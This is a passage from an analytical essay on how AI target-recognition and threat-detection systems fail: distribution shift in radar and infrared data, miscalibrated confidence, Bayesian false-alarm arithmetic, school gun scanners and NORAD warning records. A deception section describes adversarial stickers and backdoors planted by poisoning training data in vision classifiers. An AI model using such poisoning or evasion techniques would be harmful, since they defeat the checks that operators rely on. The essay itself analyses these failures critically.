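Recording even cooperative targets takes a lot of work. Eight people spent six months collecting the data for *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a public set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Fourteen labellers and two inspectors then spent about four months annotating the images. Maven's developers also had trouble with the amount of data required. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a book about the programme, reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that in 2021 and 2022 the developers cut more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use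 in Ukraine.

A vehicle's radar image depends on the viewing angle, the radar, the ground beneath the vehicle, the position of its turret and whether it carries external fuel tanks. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, consider it infeasible to measure enough combinations of these factors, so they simulate the images instead.

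Their work concerns synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path. The usual test is MSTAR, a public American dataset from the 1990s with images of ten military vehicles. In the later *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) took 3D models of the ten vehicles from the internet and simulated 21,600 radar images in less than ten minutes on one graphics card. A classifier trained only on these images correctly identified the vehicle in 86 per cent of the real ones.

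The team then varied the ground surface in 30 ways, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return. Without this variation, accuracy could fall by more than four percentage points. Training on all 648,000 variants gave an accuracy of 87 per cent, and combining two simulators with different simplifications had earlier given almost 88. These results are impressive for training without real radar images, but classifiers trained on real MSTAR images reach about 99 per cent, so training on simulated images still produces roughly ten times as many errors.

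Simulation also works better when the modellers know more about the target. Another team had reported almost 95 per cent accuracy on a data set whose simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones. Camus and colleagues found that this accuracy fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable setting. The setting would be even less favourable for an enemy's newest launcher, because outsiders may not have an accurate 3D model of it.

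Other researchers use synthetic images to add rare conditions or save on expensive sensors. *SimD3* (2026) renders drones among birds and in increasing amounts of snow, and *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) converts colour images to infrared. Both approaches can fill known gaps in the data.

### Two results from the US military

The best-known military example became public in December 2021, when Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent" when it received data from another sensor, which looked for several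 missiles from almost straight above.

The 90 per cent figure in this story was the program's own confidence during the failure, though people often retell it as a laboratory score that fell to 25 per cent in the field. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," said Simpson, who blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result cannot show which change caused the failure. Simpson also did not give the number of images or define accuracy. The case is good evidence that a military program can fail this way, though it is little help in estimating how often.

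The published figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats the report's finding that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training data emphasised deserts, and success rates dropped elsewhere. A 2026 Air Force Times article, which draws on the same Bloomberg report, adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

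*Point, click, destroy* reports that the algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The review gives no error rate for either, and the 30 per cent figure covers adverse conditions in general.

Both results are years old, and the developers have since had time to collect snowy images and replace the models. The war in Ukraine has also left many wrecked tanks that they could photograph. But the Pentagon has published no newer accuracy figures for Maven, so outsiders have to rely on open research to judge whether the underlying problem remains.

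### What newer experiments measured

The problem persists in radar imagery. *ATRNet-STAR* compares ten recognition methods on its 40 vehicle types, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the best result from any method for each change. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

| What differs between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
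| Nothing (a random split of the same images) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Downward viewing angle (15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test) | 43.1% |
| Scene (open ground in training; city, factory and woodland in the test) | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle in view | 29.0% |

No single method achieved all these results. SARATR-X had the highest accuracy in matched conditions but only 19.5 per cent in new scenes, so a buyer who relied on the matched-condition figure would have chosen badly for a war that moved from open country into a city. That figure is probably inflated as well, because a random split can put nearly identical images of the same vehicle into both training and test sets.

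Performance drops in new scenes partly because networks learn clues unrelated to the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained a network on the result. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground in each image evidently reveals which vehicle stood there, and training reinforces any clue that lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the vehicle.

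Shaya then repeated the scene change from *ATRNet-STAR*. A network trained on open ground scored 96.8 per cent on held-out images from the same scenes and 22.8 per cent in new ones. When Shaya masked most of the background in training and testing, the score in new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but masking it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from changes in the vehicles' own radar images, since nearby buildings can cast shadows over a vehicle and trees add echoes.

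Viewing angle had an equally large effect. At the downward angles used in training, Shaya's networks were mostly between 70 and 89 per cent accurate. They averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help, though using more images might. The result at 45 degrees is close to the Air Force's 25 per cent. The match is partly coincidence, because the sensors and targets were different, but it makes Simpson's account easier to believe.

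These tests require a system to identify the exact model of a civilian vehicle, which is harder than deciding whether any vehicle is there. An experiment at the German Aerospace Center came closer to testing a yes-or-no alarm. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained the same detector on five collections of thermal images and tested each version on all five. On the largest collection, the version trained on that collection missed 54 per cent of the drones, and 3 per cent of its detections were false. Among versions trained on the other collections, the share of false detections reached 76 per cent. This is a share of all detections rather than a false-alarm rate, but a crew receiving the alerts would notice it first.

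Changing only the camera could make detection less accurate. Two of the collections show the same flights at the same sites through different cameras. On a standard score from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false detections, the version trained on the second camera's images scored 0.69 on that camera, while the version trained on the first camera's images scored only 0.46. On the first camera, the version trained on the second camera's images did almost as well as the one trained on the first's. An air-defence unit that replaces its cameras therefore cannot assume that the old test results still hold, even if the new cameras are better.

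Within the same collection, the detector also did much worse in some conditions than in others. It missed 12 per cent of drones over water and 68 per cent in urban areas. It missed 38 per cent when the drone's temperature stood out from its surroundings and 65 per cent when it was similar. In one recording, the camera adjusted its contrast automatically and the detector lost a drone that a person could still see. Lenhard and colleagues counted misses frame by frame, so a system that follows objects over time would recover some of them. Even so, the best of their seven models missed more than 40 per cent.

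There is less comparable evidence for missile-warning satellites. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports a significant drop in performance when a detector of tiny infrared targets was given images of ships taken from space. A rocket plume is much hotter than a ship, and warning satellites have specialised sensors, so the size of that drop cannot be applied to missile warning.

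### Wrong with high confidence

Poor calibration was already a problem in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar ones, a high score can be almost meaningless, and the arithmetic explains why. A typical classifier calculates a raw score *z* for each label it knows and converts these into confidence scores with the formula

confidence in label *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all known labels *j*)

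Suppose a classifier has only three labels, tank, lorry and bus, and receives an image of a rocket launcher. If the raw scores are 6 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus, its confidence in "tank" is 98 per cent. The formula that converts raw scores into confidence scores makes them add up to 100 per cent across the three labels, whatever the image contains. A high confidence score for "tank" therefore means that the launcher resembles a tank more than it resembles a lorry or a bus, though it may not resemble a tank much.

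Inputs less like the training data can even get higher confidence scores. With two labels, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the difference between the raw scores. If *z* grows in proportion to some feature, such as the brightness of an echo, doubling the brightness can raise the confidence from 88 to 98 per cent, even if no training example was that bright.

Shaya tested how gaps in training data lead to wrong labels. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at viewing angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types at 15 degrees only. When shown the ten types at 60 degrees, it identified 9 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 22 per cent for a version trained without 60-degree images of any type. Adding 60-degree images for most types had therefore made the network worse at recognising the types that still lacked them. It assigned almost 90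 per cent of the test images to one of the 30 types it had seen at both angles, apparently because it had learned to associate the look of a steep angle with those types.

The same network correctly identified 69 per cent of the images of well-covered types, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Shaya calls the errors confident identifications, but the experiment recorded only which labels the network chose, not how high its scores were. It is therefore stronger evidence that the labels were wrong than that the network's confidence was high.

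### Can software recognise what it does not know?

Engineers can add a second piece of software, usually called an *out-of-distribution detector*, that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. A simple version flags every input whose highest confidence score is low, but it fails in the cases just described. Another version measures how far the network's internal representation of an input is from its representations of the training examples. Both versions compare a number with a threshold, so they have false alarms and misses of their own.

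Suppose such a detector flags 60 per cent of unfamiliar images and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and that 100 of the 10,000 images arriving each day are unfamiliar. Each day it will send analysts 60 unfamiliar images and 495 familiar ones, and miss 40 unfamiliar images. Lowering its threshold would catch more of those 40 but create more work for the analysts, whose shortage was the reason for using AI.

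The National Academies concluded in 2023 that AI models "cannot robustly detect" whether data lie outside their training distribution. Researchers have since developed many new methods for detecting such data. In academic tests with photographs, these methods generally do well when the unfamiliar images are quite different from the familiar ones, and much less well when they are similar. Military users mostly face unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, such as a new version of a known missile launcher or a decoy built to look like the real thing.

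Some changes can be detected without such software. A radar operator knows the angle from which the radar took an image, so Shaya proposes calculating how far that angle is from the nearest one in the training data for each vehicle the network might name, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This takes little computation and is easy to understand, and the same method would work for temperature or camera model. Shaya has not tested how many errors it would prevent. It would also miss vehicles that are absent from the training data and any change that nobody thought to record.

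### Deception

An enemy can also cause these failures on purpose. It may want the detector to miss an attack, or it may want false alarms so that the defender wastes missiles, strikes the wrong place or stops trusting the system.

| Means of deception | To cause a miss | To cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and decoys | Nets hide a launcher | An inflatable tank passes for a real one |
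| Altered inputs | A marking lowers the score of a real threat | A marking raises the score of a harmless object |
| Poisoned training data | The detector learns to ignore vehicles with a certain mark | The detector learns to label harmless objects as threats |
| Interference with sensors | Jamming drowns out an echo | False signals look like aircraft |

Some of these problems predate AI, and conventional detectors are vulnerable too. For example, a jammer can hide a target from a cell-averaging radar by raising the noise around it, which raises the radar's detection threshold. Learned detectors add new weaknesses because they may rely on features that people would ignore. Shaya's results suggest that a commander without technical knowledge could defeat some learned detectors by parking vehicles somewhere the training images did not cover.

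Ordinary camouflage still works against automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in the 2026 article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate rather than a controlled test result, but it comes from daily use against an enemy who is trying to hide, and manufacturers rarely understate their products' performance. Matviyuk expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Laboratory results can be very different. *YOLOatr* (2025) reports up to 99.6 per cent accuracy in recognising vehicles in thermal images at distances up to five kilometres.

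Most of the large academic literature on altered inputs concerns direct changes to the digital image that are too small for a person to notice. An enemy in the field seldom has access to the image file and has to change the object itself, in a way that works at a distance, in poor light and with a moving camera. In an experiment cited by the National Academies, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. The stickers worked in all of the laboratory images and in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers knew the classifier they wanted to fool, while a military opponent would usually have to guess.

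Poisoned data are harder to discover. Someone who can tamper with the training set may plant a *backdoor*, a hidden association between some mark and a wrong answer. The detector works normally until the mark appears. Held-out test images do not contain the mark, so the backdoor does not lower the measured accuracy. The National Academies call it intractable to test for every possible mark. They recommend protecting the data from intruders, and regard ordinary computer networks as the most likely route for most attacks on AI. This is somewhat reassuring because armed forces have long experience of guarding networks, but network security does not protect data collected in places where the enemy controls what the sensors see.

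One common defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers alter the training images in whatever small way most confuses the network, and then train it to give the right answer. Camus and colleagues use this method to make their radar classifier more robust in general. It is limited as a defence against an intelligent opponent because it covers only the kinds of alteration that the developers tried. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

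The US military's research agency, DARPA, has funded two programmes on the problem. GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, developed defences and produced public software that developers can use to attack their own models and compare the results. A later programme, SABER, is meant to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. This change of emphasis is sensible because GARD's tools help find weaknesses in a model on a computer, whereas a commander needs to know what happens when the enemy can alter only the target, the weather is bad and the crew has other sensors to consult.

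### Would broader data and larger models solve it?

There is good evidence for part of the argument that all these failures come from narrow training data and small models, and that both are disappearing.

Reuter and colleagues tested their acoustic detector on drones, microphones and places that were new to it. It detected 70 per cent of the drone sounds when trained on drone recordings alone, and 78 per cent when first trained to recognise everyday sounds from a very large general collection. Varying the training recordings artificially, for example by imitating other microphones, raised this to 82.5 per cent. On the hardest set of recordings, the rate rose from 17 to 66 per cent. The main drawback was slightly more false alarms on everyday sounds. The detector still did better on the microphones used in its training, at 92 per cent, and it detected almost nothing beyond 200 metres.

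Training on broader data can even work better than training on local data. In the German experiment, the version trained on the largest and most varied collection missed 64 per cent of the drones in a second collection, while the version trained on that second collection missed 76 per cent. The variety of the images mattered more than their number or the size of the model. Developers can still lose the benefit of broad training if they then repeatedly adjust a model to one place. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that a system with training data from many climates may do badly in the tropics if its developers validated and tuned it only in Europe.

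Large pretrained models have had more mixed results on radar images. SARATR-X was pretrained on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images, and *ATRNet-STAR* compares it with a network of the same design that lacked this radar pretraining. The pretraining raised accuracy from 71 to 89 per cent on a new frequency band and from 31 to 40 per cent at new downward angles, but only from 16 to 19.5 per cent in new scenes. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X relied on the background more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did. It scored 17 per cent in new scenes against the other network's 23, and both scores are far too low for the networks to be usable there. *ATRNet-STAR* reports the opposite order, so the ranking depends on the details of training.

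These models are small by 2026 standards, and the 180,000 images are a tiny fraction of what the leading AI companies use. Much larger models may well do better, but they would need suitable radar images to learn from, and armed forces keep most of those secret.

The remaining option is to add other kinds of measurement, which may reduce these errors. A chainsaw that fools a microphone will not fool a thermal camera, and a microphone can still detect a drone that is the same temperature as the wall behind it. Adding sensors helps less if they fail in the same conditions, and extra information can also reduce accuracy. Some of the methods in *ATRNet-STAR* use the phase of the radar waves as well as their strength. The best of these scored 30 per cent in new scenes, compared with 16.5 per cent for ConvNeXt, a high-performing method that uses only strength. At new downward viewing angles, the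 method using phase scored 28 per cent and ConvNeXt scored 43 per cent, because phase is more sensitive to changes in angle.

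## Why most alarms for rare threats are false, and what a second sensor adds

When threats are rare, a detector can perform exactly as it did in testing and still raise mostly false alarms. Harmless cases outnumber real threats so heavily that a small percentage of them sets off more alarms than all the threats together.

### What one alarm is worth

Let π be the base rate, here the chance of an attack on a given day. Let *d* be the probability that the detector raises an alarm if there is an attack, and *p* the probability that it raises one on a day without an attack. An alarm can come about in two ways. Either an attack occurs and the detector catches it, with probability π*d*, or no attack occurs and the detector errs, with probability (1 − π)*p*. The chance that an alarm is real is the share of real alarms in the total:

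P(attack | alarm) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*p*)

*Bayes' rule* shows why most alarms for rare threats are false. A hypothetical missile-warning sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, a billion days would include 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990. It would also raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

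This is a decent sensor. It raises a false alarm less than once in two and a half years, and each alarm makes an attack a thousand times more likely than it seemed before. That is enough to justify waking someone up to check, but it is far too weak to justify launching a missile.

Bayes' rule is simpler when written in odds. The odds of an attack after an alarm are the odds before the alarm multiplied by *d*/*p*, which is 990 here. This is the likelihood ratio from Neyman and Pearson's rule, applied to the alarm instead of the raw measurement. A perfect detection rate would raise the ratio only to 1,000, whereas cutting the false-alarm probability to a tenth would raise it to 9,900.

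The base rate is the least certain number in the example, because nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to estimate a daily chance. If the chance were one in 1,000, perhaps during a severe crisis, an alarm from the same sensor would be real about half the time. Engineers can use Neyman and Pearson's method to set a threshold without estimating the base rate, but an officer deciding what an alarm means has to estimate it, even if only by intuition.

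### Intruders on a computer network

The best-known version of this argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) starts with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate.

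Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. There are two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so two records in 100,000 are evidence of an intruder. With perfect detection and a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. If the detector missed 30 per cent of intrusions, the share would fall only to 58 per cent. But with a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000, only 2 per cent of the alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than misses, limit what such a system can do, and doubted that any detector could achieve a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

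The conclusion depends on the assumed number of intrusions, which Axelsson admitted was subjective. With a hundred times as many intrusions, the detector could raise a hundred times as many false alarms and two thirds of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson expected intrusions to become a smaller share of the records, because faster computers write more records and intrusions were unlikely to grow as quickly.

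Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector for rare threats, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998 per cent of the records in Axelsson's installation correctly.

### Gun scanners in the subway and in schools

Police rarely publish enough to do this calculation for real equipment, but New York's did after a trial of AI weapon scanners made by Evolv. In 30 days at 20 subway stations, police made 2,749 scans and recorded 118 false positives, according to City & State (2024). The scanners found 12 knives and no guns. About 4.3 per cent of scans therefore produced a false alarm, and about one alarm in 11 led to a knife. Some of the knives may have been harmless, since police declined to say whether they were illegal or were tools that passengers may carry, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

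The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure". The false-alarm figure supports that view better than the absence of guns does. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, a group of 2,749 passengers would include no guns about three times out of four, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found nothing. The scans were also voluntary, as Sommerfeldt notes in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways*, and anyone with a weapon could walk to another turnstile. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about how often the scanner misses guns. At the same rate of one gun per 10,000 passengers, a false-alarm probability of 4.3 per cent means about 430 false alarms for each gun, however good the scanner is at finding guns.

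Schools have fewer guns to find and many more images to check. Baltimore County, Maryland, connected Omnilert's software to more than 7,000 cameras and had it in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). If, for illustration, each camera caused one false alert every ten years, the county would still get about two a day. Omnilert's staff review alerts that exceed a set threshold before passing them to school security.

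On 20 October 2025 the software flagged a student's crumpled bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School as a possible gun. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | School safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
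| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that police handcuffed and searched the student, Taki Allen, who told a local television station that they made him kneel. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The state's inspector general for education found that the principal had watched the video and spoken to the police before noticing the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also rejected the claim that racial bias had caused the detection. In November 2026 Allen and three friends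 sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers.

The reviewers had recognised the false alarm within two minutes. The principal's call then gave the police what looked like a separate report from someone at the school, but it was based on the same video and alert.

Less than three weeks later, police responded to an alert from the system at Parkville High, another school in the county, and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a different detector, Wi-AI, but switched it off after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

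Misses have had worse consequences. A survivor of a school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert because its software, part of a system that cost more than a million dollars, did not flag the attacker's pistol. The survivor blames known limits such as camera position, distance, viewing angle and lighting, according to the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus' *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen*. A weapon can also get past a scanner that works. Education Week (2026) describes a student in Dallas who carried a gun through a school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate. School police attributed the lapse to "human error". The following year, a classmate let another gunman into the same school through a locked side door.

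*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. Whether six is a good result depends on how many guns the system missed and how many false alerts staff had to check. Those numbers can't be worked out from individual successes or failures.

### Choosing between false alarms and misses

The table shows how raising the hypothetical missile-warning sensor's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. This assumes that the sensor's scores follow a bell curve on quiet days and a second bell curve, with the same width but a higher average, during attacks.

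| False-alarm probability per day | Attacks missed | Alarms that are real | Best threshold if a miss costs this many times as much as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 130,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% | 1 in 100 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 1 in 12 | 200 |
| 1 in a million | 25% | 1 in 2 | 15 |

The last column follows from a comparison of costs. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and let *q* be the probability of an attack given what the sensor has just measured. Raising the alarm has an average cost of (1 − *q*)C_F, and staying silent has an average cost of *q*C_M. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

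*q* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed attack is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds one in 1,000. Designers can therefore have good reason to choose a threshold at which nearly all alarms are false. This makes sense only while false alarms do little harm, which depends on how people respond to them. A false alarm may lead only to a one-minute bag search, but someone could die if it sends armed police to a school.

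Because most alarms for rare threats are false, warning systems can act in stages. Officers make a phone call on weak evidence but require more before they take a step that is dangerous or hard to reverse. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies a related idea to computer networks. Acting on every signal wastes effort because so many are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies that set a waiting time. A network administrator can often wait longer than a missile-warning officer, who has only minutes.

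States may also weigh misses and false alarms differently. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. The analysis found that the writers were mainly concerned with preventing misses, in contrast to American military analysts. A greater fear of misses would be consistent with China's long history of keeping a small nuclear force, since a surprise attack that destroys most of a small force harms its owner more than the same loss would harm a state with many missiles in reserve. But the texts were about AI in general, and engineers who write about detection rates do not decide how a military responds to an alarm.

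The bell curves in the table are idealised and make high thresholds look more effective than they are. A faulty computer or a test recording loaded by mistake can look exactly like a massive attack and score far above any threshold. Operators need information from another source to recognise such a false alarm.

### Two alarms at once

Suppose the defenders add a second sensor with the same error rates as the first, and that the two sensors err independently. On a quiet day, the chance that both raise an alarm is *p*², or one in a million. During an attack, both detect it with probability 0.99², or 98 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives

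P(attack | two alarms) = (10⁻⁶ × 0.98) / (10⁻⁶ × 0.98 + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.5

An alarm from both sensors is real about half the time, compared with one time in 1,000 for an alarm from a single sensor. A single sensor set to the highest threshold in the table could nearly match the pair's reliability, but it would miss 25 per cent of attacks, while the pair misses 2 per cent.

Adding a second independent sensor can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that nobody can lower the probability of one type of error without raising the other, but that applies to moving the threshold on one detector. If each of two sensors has a false-alarm probability of one in 100 and misses 0.1 per cent of attacks, as in the table's top row, both give a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and the pair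 misses 0.2 per cent of attacks. Both rates are lower than those of the original single sensor.

All of this depends on independence. Let *r* be the correlation between the two sensors' false alarms, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The probability of a double false alarm is then

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability of a coincidence. The second is the extra probability from shared causes, and because it contains *p* instead of *p*², even a small correlation can make it most of the total.

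| Correlation *r* | A double false alarm occurs about once in | Double alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700 years | 1 in 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,400 years | 1 in 3 |
| 0.01 | 250 years | 1 in 12 |
| 0.1 | 27 years | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 years | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the sensors' false alarms removes most of the benefit of the second sensor. When one raises a false alarm, the other does too about one time in ten, instead of the one time in 1,000 expected if their false alarms were independent.

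The two sensors in dual phenomenology must rely on different physics. Two infrared satellites looking at the same cloud could both mistake reflected sunlight for a rocket, but the sunlight will not produce a radar echo. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call the American pairing of satellites and ground radars "an important cross-check for evaluating ambiguous data" in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

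Using sensors that work on different physical principles removes only some of the shared causes of error. The data from both sensors may pass through the same computer or communications link, and an enemy may interfere with both sensors. With machine learning, the training data can be another shared cause. If two classifiers learned from the same collection of missile launches, both may misjudge a launch unlike any in it, even though one uses infrared images and the other uses radar.

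*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and ensuring that officials can always check an AI conclusion against independent sources. Different training data would help if one data set is faulty. But algorithms that all use data from the same satellite will still share its errors, so the independent sources matter more. The principal's call in Baltimore County shows how easily people can mistake a repeat of the same alarm for confirmation.

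### The North American record, 1977 to 1983

The best public statistics on missile warning come from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together. In those years, the duty officers of four command posts held a *missile display conference* by telephone when a sensor picked up something unexplained. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president. Marsh obtained the yearly totals of these conferences from the Air Force.

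| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, NORAD evaluated 999 possible threats to North America. Six led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack. Hart and Goldwater give the same figures for 1979 and report that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

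Some of the 999 cases were correct detections of Soviet missile tests, and officers only had to establish that the missiles were no threat. Marsh attributes the sixfold increase to more sensitive sensors, which operators had to calibrate and test, to more Soviet missile tests, and to new criteria for calling a conference. The increase therefore does not show that the equipment was getting worse. The system has to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the operators, a trade-off that Hart and Goldwater describe as "a continuing problem".

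Hart and Goldwater describe four of the six threat assessment conferences, those from 1979 and 1980. One followed a radar's detection of a falling rocket body, and another followed a Soviet training launch of four missiles, one of which seemed to have an unusual path. The other two alarms came from simulated data in NORAD's computer and a bad chip in its communications equipment. Both of these faults were in machinery that handled data from many sensors. A second kind of sensor gives no protection against such faults unless officers can see that sensor's data by another route.

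Marsh used the record to estimate how long it would take for false alarms to imitate a confirmed attack. The calculation assumes one serious false alarm a year. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a counterstrike would need at least three minutes to launch, so two false alarms would have to begin within 27 minutes of each other. The probability is

27 / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.00005

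which corresponds to an average wait of more than 19,000 years. If the United States were willing to act on one kind of sensor, a policy that Marsh calls launch on warning, a false alarm could put the president in that position about once a year.

Marsh's comparison shows how much a second sensor can add, but its figure of 19,000 years holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent of each other. If one false alarm in 100 affected both kinds of sensor at once, the wait would be about 100 years. Two of the four conferences in 1979 and 1980 began with faults in shared equipment, so a rate like that is hard to dismiss.

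Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, also used NORAD's data and reached a much more alarming result. They estimated that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting every missile display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, which makes false alarms seem far more frequent. Marsh's reassuring figure also applies to a rule that requires two kinds of sensor, whereas the 50 per cent estimate applies to a rule that requires only one.

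The two-sensor rule may be weakest in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the United States and Russia require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but only one when tensions are high. Its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. Intelligence that an attack was likely could therefore replace a second sensor. In a crisis, even the unexplained loss of a sensor could count as a sign of attack, because NORAD feared sabotage.

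It is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, and Bayes' rule requires it if an attack really has become more likely. However, nobody can measure the false-alarm rate of a judgement about an enemy's intentions as they can for a radar. If that judgement is wrong, the two-source rule still appears to be in force, although only one source has detected anything.

### What a fused verdict conceals

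*Sensor fusion* combines data from several sensors into one result. A learned model might take in the infrared images and the radar tracks and output "ballistic missile, 91 per cent". The case for fusion is strong. Richter and Tom acknowledge that it can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if one of them fails. It can also speed up detection. In theory, it is also the best possible method. A model that used the correct likelihood ratio for all the data together would miss fewer attacks than a rule requiring two separate alarms, at the same false-alarm rate.

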